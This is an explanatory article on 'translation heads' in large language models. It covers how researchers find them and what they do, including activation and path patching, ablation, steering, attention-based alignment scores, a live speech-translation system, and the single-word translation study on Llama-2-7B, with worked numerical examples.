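# Translation heads in large language models: how they are identified and what they do

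## What is a translation head?

Large language models can translate between dozens of languages, although their developers train them mostly to continue text. Each model contains hundreds of small units called attention heads, which work in parallel. A translation head is an attention head that helps the model translate text from one language into another. Only a few heads seem to matter much for this. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 5 percent of heads were crucial for translating single words, and *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) put the share for whole sentences at about 1 percent. Showing that a head matters is easier than showing what it does, and both depend on how the model is built.

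### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model translates in the same way, so after "English: dog. French:" the most likely next token should be "chien". A user can also prompt for a translation with a few translated examples instead of an instruction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) lists English-to-French translation among the tasks that a model can learn from examples in its prompt, without retraining.

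Almost all such models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every head and MLP computes a result from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the results from earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

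The MLP processes each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. Any information about "dog" that the model uses to produce "chien" therefore has to pass through the heads. This is one reason to look for translation there, though MLPs still process that information afterward. There is also some evidence from training. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which changes to attention mattered much more than changes to MLPs when researchers adapted models across languages.

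A toy example shows what one head does. Take three tokens, "dog", "French" and ":", with the model about to predict what follows the colon. From the residual stream at each position the head computes a query, a key and a value, using a separate learned matrix for each. It then compares the colon's query with the key at every position up to and including the colon. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the matching entries and add them up), which the head divides by the square root of the key's length. Suppose the colon's query is (2, 1, 0, 1):

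| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (4, 0) |
| French | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 2) |
| : | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 1) |

The attention weights come from the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. Here e³ is 20.09, e¹ is 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, which add up to 23.80, so "dog" gets 20.09/23.80 = 0.844. Next the head adds up the values in proportion to these weights:

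0.844 × (4, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.042 × (1, 1) ≈ (3.42, 0.27)

An output matrix then converts this short vector to the length of the residual stream. If the matrix turns (a, b) into (a, b, b − a), the head adds (3.42, 0.27, −3.15) to the stream. If the stream at the colon was (1, 0, 2), it becomes (4.42, 0.27, −1.15). Real vectors are far longer. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 numbers and each query, key and value had 64.

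Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it writes, as the example shows. If we set the value of "dog" to (0, 0) and change nothing else, the head still gives "dog" 84 percent of its attention but writes only (0.04, 0.27, 0.23), none of which comes from "dog". A picture of the attention weights would look the same in both cases.

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, usually counting from zero. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its heads are numbered from (0, 0) to (11, 11). In Zhang and colleagues' work on Llama-2-7B, head (31, 8) is head 8 of layer 31, which some papers would write as L31H8 or [31, 8]. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, and head (31, 8) of another model may do something quite different.

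### From cross-attention to one continuous text

The original transformer had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produced the translation one token at a time. Cross-attention linked the two, using queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. Researchers who wanted to see how the two languages connected could therefore look at cross-attention.

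Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found specialised heads in the encoders of these systems in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. Some heads attended to neighbouring words, some to grammatically related words such as a verb's subject, and one to the rarest words in the sentence. With some further training, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian system and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100.

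Most current language models have only a decoder. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one text, and the model applies the same self-attention to all of it. Any link between the languages must therefore pass through heads that can also attend to everything else in the prompt. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a simultaneous translation system built on Google's Gemma model. The system's developers selected the heads that best followed the source sentence, but in a check on 78 examples, attention to source tokens averaged only 17 percent, while 81 percent went to other parts of the prompt. Because such a model has no separate block of attention for translation, researchers have to search all the heads.

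### Testing a head by changing it

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose the clean prompt is "English: dog. French:" and the corrupted prompt is "English: house. French:". The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves the output of one head, then runs the corrupted prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. The measure is the change in the log-probability of the token that was correct for the clean prompt:

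Δ = ln p("chien" | corrupted prompt, head patched) − ln p("chien" | corrupted prompt)

As a hypothetical example, if "chien" has probability 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.20 after patching, Δ is ln(0.20/0.02) = ln 10, or about 2.3. The same rise of 0.18 from 0.70 to 0.88 gives a Δ of only 0.23. Because Δ is logarithmic, a head scores higher for making an unlikely token plausible than for adding the same probability to a token that was already likely.

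A large Δ here means that the head carries something that differs between "dog" and "house". It does not show how the model knows to write French, because both prompts specify French. To test that, the experimenter would change "French" to "German" in the corrupted prompt and leave "dog" alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in another landmark locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and swapping in an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model stores the language. Results can also depend on the choice of metric and corruption method, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found.

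The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a clean output into a corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted output into a clean run tests whether the model needs the original. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the answers can differ. If either of two heads can supply the source word, corrupting one changes little because the other still supplies it. If the model needs both, restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back. Some models also have backup heads, which become active only after an experimenter disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so a head can look much less important than it is.

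Ablation removes a head's contribution instead of swapping it. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that such an output never occurs in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Zeroing is also easy to get wrong. Code that Huang audited applied the zeroing after the output matrix had mixed the layer's heads together, so it removed part of every head's contribution. The faulty and corrected versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

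Another version, mean ablation, replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If every prompt in the set asks for French, a head that always writes the same "French" signal has an average equal to that signal, so mean ablation leaves the signal in place and could hide the head completely. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over altered prompts that no longer ask for a translation. A third version blocks the head's attention to chosen positions.

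Steering adds a signal to the model instead of removing one. Lasnier and colleagues average a head's output over many prompts that contain translated examples, then pass the average through the output matrix to get a steering vector. They multiply this vector by a constant and add it to the residual stream at the head's layer each time the model generates a token. The test prompt names neither the task nor a language. If the model translates anyway, the added vectors were enough to cause it, whereas ablation shows whether the model can translate without the head.

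Most experiments on whole sentences use FLORES, a dataset of the same sentences in many languages. The FLORES-200 edition covers more than 200 languages, with 997 sentences for development and 1,012 for testing. Because the sentences match across languages, researchers can change the target language of a prompt and keep its content fixed. BLEU scores the output by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. For scale, the larger model of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 from English into German and 41.8 into French, both records for a single model at the time. A good translation can score low if its wording differs from the reference ("the physician came late" for "the doctor arrived late"), and a low score can't distinguish a model that lost the meaning from one that wrote in the wrong language.

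### Why random heads are the control

In a ranking of several hundred heads, some will come out on top even if the scores are mostly noise, and removing parts of a network can do harm whatever those parts were doing. Experimenters therefore compare the effect of removing or steering the top-ranked heads with the effect of doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Huang made a similar comparison in GPT-2 small, removing one head at a time. Huang picked the five heads whose removal most hurt a simple copying task and tested them on new examples, again one by one. Removing one of them cut the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and averaged the single-head effects within each set. The typical average was 0.029, and no set reached 0.412. Sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads averaged little more,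 at 0.051.

That shows the heads matter more than others, but not that they matter for copying in particular. Huang also measured the damage to an arithmetic task. For the chosen heads, copying suffered more than arithmetic, but random heads could show a gap as large fairly often (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger rerun). Likewise, a translation head that beats random heads when tested only on translation could be a head that the model needs for nearly everything.

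### Four jobs, and several meanings of one name

To translate "dog" as "chien", the model has to find the source word that comes next in the translation, and a head can help by attending to it. Heads that do this reliably are called token alignment heads. Carrying the word's meaning forward is a separate job, because a head can attend to "dog" and write other information about it, or get its meaning from a later position where an earlier head has already put it. The model must also choose French as the output language, and Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that do this language heads. Finally, the model needs a signal that the task is translation, so that it produces a French word with the same meaning as the source rather than a different one that would be just as grammatical. One head may do several of these jobs.

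Not every method can detect every job a translation head might do. A steering vector averaged over hundreds of sentences can represent "write French" or "keep the meaning", but hardly "dog", because averaging mostly removes the individual words. Swapping the source sentence has the opposite bias. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find heads that raise the probability of the right translation when the model has read the matching source sentence rather than another one. Both prompts ask for the same language, so the comparison misses heads that only set the language.

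The names vary accordingly. Zhang and colleagues divide their crucial heads into source heads, indicator heads (which attend to cues such as a language name or a colon) and positional heads. Lasnier and colleagues reserve "translation heads" for heads that signal sameness of meaning, and treat language heads separately. A wider definition is more useful for comparing the studies. Under it, a translation head is any attention head that experiments have shown to help produce text in one language from text in another. The narrower group that Lasnier and colleagues describe can then be called equivalence heads.

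## Can the heads be found by watching where they attend?

The most direct way to look for translation heads is to record the attention weights while a model translates and check whether each new word attends to the word it translates. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Salute the Classic*, using a version of Llama-2-7B that they had fine-tuned to translate German into English. For the sentence "Heute gehe ich in den Park" and its translation "Today, I'm going to the park", they averaged the attention weights across the model's 32 layers. "Today" should have attended to "Heute" and "park" to "Park", but the English tokens all tended to attend to the same German token, "in". Pang and colleagues concluded that extracting word alignments from the attention weights of a large language model isn't feasible.

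They connect the pattern to earlier research in which language models gathered information at one token and then attended heavily to it. That may explain why "in" stood out, although they tested only one sentence. The average does not show what any single head was doing.

Suppose ten heads are active when the model is about to write "park". One gives 90 percent of its attention to "Park" and 2 percent to "in". The other nine each give 5 percent to "Park" and 40 percent to "in". On average, "Park" gets 13.5 percent and "in" gets 36.2 percent, so the average favors the wrong word even though one head attends mostly to the right one. If that head attends mostly to the right word every time, it contains the whole alignment, but the average could still match every English word to "in".

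Averaging also loses information when several source words could plausibly be translated next and different heads attend to different ones. *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) analyzes an older encoder-decoder system with eight heads. At each step, the researchers recorded which source word each head attended to most and how likely the system was to translate that word next. These words had an average negative log-likelihood of 5.27 (lower means more likely), compared with 13.57 for random words. That placed them between the fifth and sixth most likely candidates, so the heads were often attending to several plausible next words at once. A translation of the German sentence above could begin with "Today" or "I'm", and one head might attend to "Heute" while another attends to "ich".

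### Scoring one head at a time

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for individual heads that map source tokens to target tokens. They rank heads by a Translation Score, which is the share of target tokens for which the head attends most to the correct source token. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a sentence and its translation, and match each target token to the source token it translates. Leave out target tokens that have no match.
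2. Run the model on the translation. For each matched target token, find the source token that gets the most attention from the head.
3. Count a hit whenever this is the matching source token, and divide the hits by the number of matched target tokens.

For example, "She often reads novels" translates into French as "Elle lit souvent des romans". The numbers below are invented attention weights for one head, with each word treated as one token.

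| Target token | She | often | reads | novels | Correct source token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elle | **0.30** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | She | hit |
| lit | 0.03 | 0.10 | **0.25** | 0.06 | reads | hit |
| souvent | 0.02 | 0.11 | **0.19** | 0.03 | often | miss |
| des | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.20** | none | left out |
| romans | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.35** | novels | hit |

There are four matched tokens and three hits, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

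The two languages order their words differently here, which helps distinguish heads that match meanings from heads that only track position. A head that always attended to the source word in the same position would get "Elle" right, but it would attend to "often" for "lit" and to "reads" for "souvent". If the word order were identical, the same head could score perfectly without matching any meanings. Scores also depend on sentence length. A head that picked source tokens at random would be right 25 percent of the time with four source tokens and 5 percent of the time with twenty, so a head's score is most informative when compared with the scores of other heads on the same sentences.

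The weights in each row add up to much less than 1 because the rest of the head's attention goes to other parts of the prompt. The score does not depend on how much attention goes there. As long as the comparison covers only the source sentence, the head would still get a hit in the row for "lit" if it gave 0.002 to "reads" and 0.001 to each of the other source words.

The score also depends on the alignments from the first step, which researchers now often get from another language model that could make mistakes. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports two rankings of a related kind of head in Qwen-2.5-7B, one using alignments from a Qwen3 model and the other using alignments from GPT-4.1. The two lists of the top 50 heads were identical for English and shared 48 heads for Chinese. The choice between these two aligners made little difference,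 though both could make the same mistakes.

### A few heads in every model

Liu and colleagues found token alignment heads in every language model they studied. These heads were a small fraction of each model's heads, and largely the same ones were active for different language pairs.

Removing the heads made translation sharply worse, whereas removing randomly chosen heads from outside the group had little effect. The attention patterns are therefore unlikely to be a mere by-product. Removing the heads harmed translation more than it harmed other multilingual tasks, although the effect on those tasks varied.

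However, removing a head takes away everything it writes, including anything it picked up from other parts of the prompt. The model might need an alignment head for the source word it carries, or for a signal it also carries about the task or the output language. *Disentangling meaning from language in LLM-based machine translation* (2026) similarly notes that earlier research on alignment heads leaves it unclear whether their outputs form useful representations of the task.

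An experimenter could separate these possibilities by keeping a head's attention weights fixed and replacing only the value it reads from the source word. If the model is translating "dog" into French and the head receives the value for "house" instead, a shift in the output toward "maison" would show that the head carries the word. If the output stayed the same, the head might be doing something else, or other heads might also be supplying "dog".

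Liu and colleagues also followed the heads through pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to continue text. The number of heads rose quickly, then stabilised, and eventually the model pruned some of them. Several heads may learn to align words early on, with later training making some of them redundant. But the count depends on the score a head needs to qualify, so a head that slips just below the cutoff is no longer counted, even if its behaviour has hardly changed.

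Liu and colleagues also used the same heads to filter multilingual training text, and training on the filtered text improved the models' translation. This makes sense if alignment heads show clear matches in good translations and few in badly paired sentences. Showing that the heads have a particular advantage would require the filtered text to outperform an equal amount of text selected by a simpler method.

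### Using the heads in a live translator

A system that translates speech as it happens must keep deciding how much it can safely translate. Translating too soon forces it to guess what the speaker will say next, but it falls behind if it waits too long. *AlignAtt4LLM* describes a system that uses alignment heads to make this decision when translating English speech into German, Italian or Chinese.

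One model transcribes the speech, and Gemma-4 E4B translates the transcript. Each time the transcript grows, Gemma drafts up to 16 more tokens of the translation. For each drafted token, the system checks which source word the alignment heads point to. When it reaches a token that depends on a word the speaker hasn't finished, it discards that token and everything after it.

Suppose the speaker has finished the first four words, and the heads point to words 1, 2, 4, 7 and 3 for the five drafted tokens. The system outputs the first three tokens and drops the other two. It drops the fifth, even though word 3 is available, because it stops at the first token whose word is not yet available. It drafts the rest again after more words arrive.

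To choose the heads, the developers used GPT-5-mini to align words in existing translations, then calculated the Translation Score for all 336 of Gemma's heads. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair (2.4 percent of the total), most of them in a limited group of later layers. While running, the system normalises the attention weights from the eight heads, averages them and smooths the result before looking for the peak.

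On sentences that they hadn't used to choose the heads, the developers compared the best eight heads with all 336 together:

| Language pair | Top 8 heads | All 336 heads | Aligned tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 90.40% | 68.49% | 11,209 |
| English–Chinese | 93.48% | 65.79% | 7,582 |
| English–Italian | 91.90% | 67.42% | 12,056 |

The eight heads found the correct source token over 90 percent of the time, so attention in a decoder-only model can clearly reveal word alignment. All the heads together were still right about two-thirds of the time, much better than the results from Pang and colleagues would suggest, so averaging seems to make the alignment less clear without always removing it. The two tests used different models and languages, and how each combined the heads may also matter.

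Of the 17 percent of attention that went to the source sentence, 9 percentage points went to tokens that were already available and 8 to tokens that were not. For the tokens that the system decided to output, the share on unavailable source tokens fell to 1 percent. A head can therefore identify the source word very accurately even when most of its attention goes elsewhere. The system works because it considers only the source part of the prompt and picks the word there that gets the most attention.

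More accurate alignment did not lead to better translations in the finished system. In a separate English–German test, the version with eight heads scored 0.879 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality, and the version with all 336 scored 0.885. The eight-head version had a slightly shorter average delay, 1.96 seconds instead of 2.06. The difference grew to about 0.18 seconds when the developers counted computing time, because the eight-head version recalculated far less attention.

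In its fastest setting, the full system scored 28.76 BLEU for German, against 22.35 for the competition organisers' baseline. It also beat the baseline for Italian, 40.10 to 30.63, but scored below it for Chinese, 36.01 to 40.85. The baseline was a different system, so the gains can't all be attributed to the alignment heads. Gemma also translates with all its heads, whichever ones the system monitors. The results therefore show that the eight heads are good indicators of which source word Gemma is translating, but not whether Gemma needs them to translate.

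### Changing where a head attends

Some translation choices depend on an earlier sentence. In "The lamp is old. It flickers", a German translator has to translate "it" as "sie" rather than "er" or "es", because "Lampe" is feminine. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help with choices like this by both observing and changing where the heads attended.

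The researchers tested the model with several versions of a translation that differed in one word, such as "Er flackert", "Sie flackert" and "Es flackert". The model got an example right if it gave the correct version the highest probability. They then forced one head to give 99 percent of its attention to a chosen token, such as the noun that the pronoun refers to, and measured the change in accuracy.

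To do this, they replaced the chosen token's score before the softmax step. If C is the desired share of attention and there is one chosen token, the new score is:

new score = ln[C / (1 − C) × (sum of e^score over all the other tokens)]

In the toy head from the previous section, "dog", "French" and the colon had scores of 3, 1 and 0. To give "French" 99 percent of the attention, its score must rise to ln[99 × (20.09 + 1)] = ln 2,088, or about 7.64. The attention on "dog" then falls from 84.4 percent to just under 1 percent.

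So the change always takes attention away from something else. If accuracy falls, the reason may be that the head now attends less to a token it needed. Maka and colleagues consider a rise in accuracy easier to interpret, since it suggests that the extra attention helped. But part of the rise could still come from reducing attention to a misleading token.

EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model, chose the right German pronoun 83.14 percent of the time before any changes. For four combinations of head and chosen token, the researchers forced the attention as described. Separately, they retrained each head to attend more to that token by itself:

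| Head | When writing the German pronoun, attend more to | Gain from forcing attention | Gain from retraining | BLEU after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (19, 4) | the German noun | +2.84 points | +2.72 points | 21.33 |
| (18, 6) | the German noun | +3.00 | +2.25 | 21.19 |
| (18, 6) | the position just before the German noun | +2.64 | +1.95 | 20.90 |
| (21, 15) | the English pronoun | +3.58 | +1.00 | 21.39 |

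The model's original BLEU score was 21.41, so overall translation quality stayed about the same or dropped slightly. COMET, another automatic measure, also barely changed. BLEU is a poor test of pronoun choice because it counts all the words, and only a few depend on an earlier sentence. The improvement is real but narrow, and retraining didn't always reproduce it.

The last row is surprising because the English word "it" doesn't reveal the gender of the German noun. But earlier layers may have added information about the lamp to the vector at "it" before the model writes the German pronoun. If so, a head that attends to the matching source word could pick up more than that word's own meaning.

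### Searching with gradients

Testing every head with every relevant token takes thousands of runs, even for a small model. Maka and colleagues used gradients to decide which combinations were worth testing. A gradient estimates how much a result would change if one number inside the model changed slightly. Here the number is an attention weight, and the result is a measure of how badly the model confuses the right word with a wrong one:

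loss = max(0, probability of the most likely wrong word − probability of the right word)

If the model gives "er" a probability of 0.5 and "sie" 0.3, the loss is 0.2. If it gives "sie" 0.6 and "er" 0.3, the loss is zero, because the correct pronoun is already more likely. The gradient shows which attention weights would reduce the loss if they rose. Maka and colleagues averaged the gradients over many examples, ranked the combinations and in most cases ran the full test on only the top 3 percent. This cut the computation by more than 96 percent and let them study 50 combinations of model, language pair and type of ambiguity.

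The quality of the ranking depended heavily on the choice of loss. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well it placed the useful combinations near the top. The ranking from their loss scored 0.54, while the ranking from a more common loss, based only on the probability of the right word, scored 0.005. One likely reason is that a change can make both the right word and a wrong word more probable, which doesn't help the model choose between them.

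Gradients describe only small changes, while the full test moves the attention to 99 percent. When the researchers varied the attention in steps, the gradient for a single example sometimes switched from positive to negative. The average over many examples was steadier. Gradients were therefore good enough for a shortlist, but the researchers still had to change each head on it to find out whether it helped.

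### High attention, no effect

Some heads attended strongly to a relevant word but had no measurable effect on the model's choices. For example, when EuroLLM 1.7B was about to write the translated pronoun, its head (14, 9) attended heavily to the position just before the source pronoun. Maka and colleagues varied that attention from 1 percent to 99 percent. Accuracy didn't rise significantly when they increased it or fall significantly when they reduced it.

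They suggest that other heads do the same job. Head (15, 9), for example, attends to the source pronoun itself. Such redundancy could also explain why the removal experiment by Liu and colleagues had such a large effect. They removed a whole group of alignment heads, which would have included many of the substitutes.

Maka and colleagues distinguish between heads that attend to a word, heads whose attention to it is necessary for the model to perform well, and heads that would help more if they attended to it more. Attention weights alone can identify only the first kind. An experimenter has to reduce the attention to identify the second kind and increase it to identify the third. These tests still don't show what a head outputs, which may include nothing from the word it attends to most.

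A search based on word alignment will also miss heads that help with translation in other ways, such as indicator heads. Zhang and colleagues found these by first changing head outputs and then examining where the important heads attended. A head that always attends to "French" could be essential for producing French and still have a Translation Score close to zero.

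## Which heads matter when a model translates a single word?

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers), and had it translate one word at a time.

Translating single words makes the experiment much simpler because there is only one source word to align. The researchers chose words, mostly nouns, that are one token in both English and the other language, so the model's prediction for one token shows whether it has the right translation. They began with 139 Chinese words, since many common Chinese words are single tokens and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, then repeated the experiment with 120 German, 115 Russian and 118 French words.

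Lasnier and colleagues point out that when an answer has several tokens, the experimenter has to decide at which token to measure a head's effect. Suppose a model splits the German word "Schmetterling" (butterfly) into "Sch", "metter" and "ling". Once it has written "Schmetter", it can probably finish the word without using the English word, so a head that supplied the meaning might have no effect on the last token.

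Translating single words leaves out much of what makes translation difficult, including word order, grammatical agreement and words whose translation depends on the sentence around them.

### The prompts

A typical clean prompt was:

`English: "cloud" - 中文: "`

Here 中文 means "Chinese", and the correct next token is 云. The corrupted prompt had "Nothing" in place of the language name:

`English: "cloud" - Nothing: "`

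Other pairs changed "How do you say" to "How do you eat", or changed a question about a word's translation to one about its flavor. Zhang and colleagues required the altered prompts to be about as fluent as the originals, as measured by a language model. They also required more than 90 percent agreement among human annotators that the altered prompts no longer asked for a translation.

These changes don't all test the same thing. Replacing 中文 with "Nothing" removes the translation request, the target language and the only Chinese characters in the prompt. A head that matters in this comparison might only be making the model write Chinese characters. "How do you eat 'cloud' in Chinese?" still includes the target language, so it comes closer to isolating the request.

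The source word is "cloud" in both prompts, which limits what the comparison can find. In the pair above, the changed word comes after "cloud", and in a decoder-only model later words can't affect the vectors at earlier ones. The vector at "cloud" is therefore the same in both runs, and so is the value that any head reads from it. Only the amount of attention a head gives "cloud" can differ. If a head gives it 70 percent of its attention in the clean run and 5 percent in the corrupted one, the head passes on much less of that value in the corrupted run, and the experiment can detect the difference. A head that gives "cloud" 70 percent in both runs could be the model's main source for the word and still have almost no measured effect.

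### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, a changed head output affects everything after it, including later heads. Path patching measures the effect along a chosen route between two parts of the model, a sender and a receiver. For Zhang and colleagues the sender was one attention head and the receiver was the model's output. They measured the logit of the correct word, which is the raw score that the model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For one pair of prompts, the procedure is:

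1. Run the clean prompt. Save the output of every head and record the logit of 云.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted run at the final position. Hold all the other heads at their clean outputs, and let the MLPs respond to the change.
4. Compare the new logit of 云 with the original.

The score is the relative change:

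score = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

If the logit falls from 20 to 19, the score is −1/20, or −5 percent. The researchers averaged the score over all the prompts and repeated the procedure for every head.

Suppose head A, in an early layer, passes on the information that the target language is Chinese, and head B's attention to "cloud", in a later layer, depends on this information. Ordinary patching of A also changes B, and the logit might fall from 20 to 17. Path patching holds B fixed, so the logit might fall only to 19.5. This drop of 0.5 is the part of A's effect that doesn't depend on B or any other head.

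Holding the other heads fixed also stops backup heads from compensating, but it understates the effect of heads that work mainly through other heads. Path patching also measures no effect when a head moves information to an earlier position in the prompt, because only another head could carry that information to the final position. The method therefore favors heads in later layers. It captures the whole effect of a head in the last layer, since there are no later heads to hold fixed, but for a head in layer 15 it leaves out everything that passes through heads in the 16 layers above.

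Another weakness of the score is that it can be the same whether a patch lowers every logit equally or lowers only the correct translation's logit. Only the second changes the probabilities, because they depend on the differences between logits. Suppose 云 has a logit of 20 and the runner-up has 18, which makes 云 about 7.4 times as likely. Lowering both logits by 1 gives a score of −5 percent and leaves that ratio unchanged. Lowering only 云's logit by 1 gives the same score but reduces the ratio to about 2.7. A removal test that counts correct translations doesn't have this problem.

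### Replacing only part of a head's output

A head's output may contain information that is unrelated to translation but differs between the two prompts, such as whether the last few words make grammatical sense. Swapping the whole output changes that information too, so in the final version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues introduced subspace-intervened path patching, which swaps only the part of the output that they link to translation.

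According to PaperNotes' unsigned summary of *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, the researchers collect a component's outputs on many pairs of prompts, with and without a request to translate, and calculate the differences. They then separate these differences into directions that reflect translation in general and directions specific to the dataset. They swap only the part of the output that lies in the subspace formed by the translation directions.

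In a simple case, a head outputs three numbers and only the first concerns translation. If the head outputs (5, 2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 4, 0) on the corrupted one, the patched output is (1, 2, 1). Real translation directions usually combine many numbers, so the general formula is:

patched output = WWᵀ × corrupted output + (I − WWᵀ) × clean output

The columns of W are the translation directions. Multiplying a vector by WWᵀ keeps the part that lies along them, and multiplying it by I − WWᵀ keeps the rest.

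Subspace patching is more precise than whole-vector patching, but it can go wrong in a way that whole-vector patching can't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that it can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that the model wasn't using for the task.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 4 when the prompt asks for a translation and 0 when it doesn't, but no later part of the model uses it. The second strongly affects the answer, but is 0 in both cases. Replacing the whole output, (4, 0), with the corrupted output, (0, 0), has no effect. Now suppose the chosen direction mixes the two numbers equally, so W is (1, 1)/√2. The part of (4, 0) along this direction is (2, 2), and the rest is (2, −2). Patching replaces (2, 2) with the corresponding part of the corrupted output, which is (0, 0), so the patched output is (2, −2). The second number was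 0 in both original runs but is now −2, so the answer changes. The head looks important although the model doesn't use it to tell the prompts apart.

An experimenter can guard against this by checking that the same heads also matter when their whole outputs are changed. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues swapped whole outputs and also found that fewer than 5 percent of heads were crucial. The sparsity is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of subspace, but any particular head might still appear crucial only because of that choice.

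### A small group of heads

Zhang and colleagues counted a head as crucial if patching it changed the correct word's logit by at least 1 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, or at most 51, met this threshold. Most were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers, and many were crucial for more than one language pair. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, a model from another company similar in size to Llama-2-7B, also had only a few important heads, concentrated in the middle layers.

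Head (31, 8) had the largest effect. It is in the last layer, where path patching captures a head's full contribution, so it may not be more important than a head in layer 15 whose contribution passes partly through other heads and is only partly captured. This undercounting could also explain why few crucial heads were found in the early layers.

The removal test gives stronger evidence. According to PaperNotes, word-translation accuracy fell from 90 percent to below 30 percent as the researchers removed more of the crucial heads. When they removed random heads instead, accuracy changed by less than 2 percent. Most of the crucial heads are in the middle layers, so a stricter control would draw the random heads from those layers too.

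Removal also takes away more than patching did. Patching always left "cloud" in place, but removal replaced each head's output with an average over prompts with many different words, which contained little about "cloud" in particular. The fall in accuracy could therefore come from losing information about the source word, the signal to translate it, or both.

### Source, indicator and positional heads

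To find out what the crucial heads were doing, Zhang and colleagues looked at where each one attended while the model was about to write the answer. They sorted the heads into three groups:

| Role | Where the head attends | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Source head | the word to translate, such as "cloud" | the meaning of the word |
| Indicator head | cues such as 中文 and the colon | the task and the target language |
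| Positional head | particular positions in the prompt, whatever word is there | the place in the sequence |

The patching showed that these heads affect the answer, but the last column of the table is only an inference from the attention weights. Other researchers have since classified some of these heads differently.

Each source head attends to "cloud", but the experiment selected these heads because their outputs changed when the translation request was removed. A source head might supply the meaning of "cloud", or its output might mainly indicate that the task is translation. Changing the source word while keeping the request would distinguish between these possibilities.

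The indicator role also combines two functions, since 中文 marks the task as translation and specifies Chinese as the output language. Replacing it with the name of another language would separate these functions.

### From the heads to the answer

The MLPs process what the heads have gathered at the final position. Zhang and colleagues found that the MLPs with a large effect on the answer were mostly in layer 15 and above. The last MLP had by far the greatest effect. According to PaperNotes, it accounted for up to 50 percent of the change in the correct word's logit, though the figure in the first version of the paper was 70 percent. The last MLP helps determine every token the model writes, so its large effect isn't necessarily specific to translation.

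To see what information the MLPs were handling, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between vectors inside the model and its unembedding vectors. The model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary and uses it to calculate that token's logit at the end. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In 100 English-to-Chinese examples, the input to the early MLPs had almost no similarity to the source word. This similarity rose sharply between layers 15 and 25, soon after crucial heads such as (15, 12) and (16, 26), and then declined. Similarity to the indicator tokens began to rise after layer 12 and peaked in the last layers. From layer 15 onward, the MLPs' output became increasingly similar to the correct Chinese word. Similarity to random English words stayed close to zero, so the vectors weren't just becoming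 more like English words in general.

This suggests that in the middle layers, heads first bring the source word and the request to the final position, and MLPs then turn them into the answer over the following layers.

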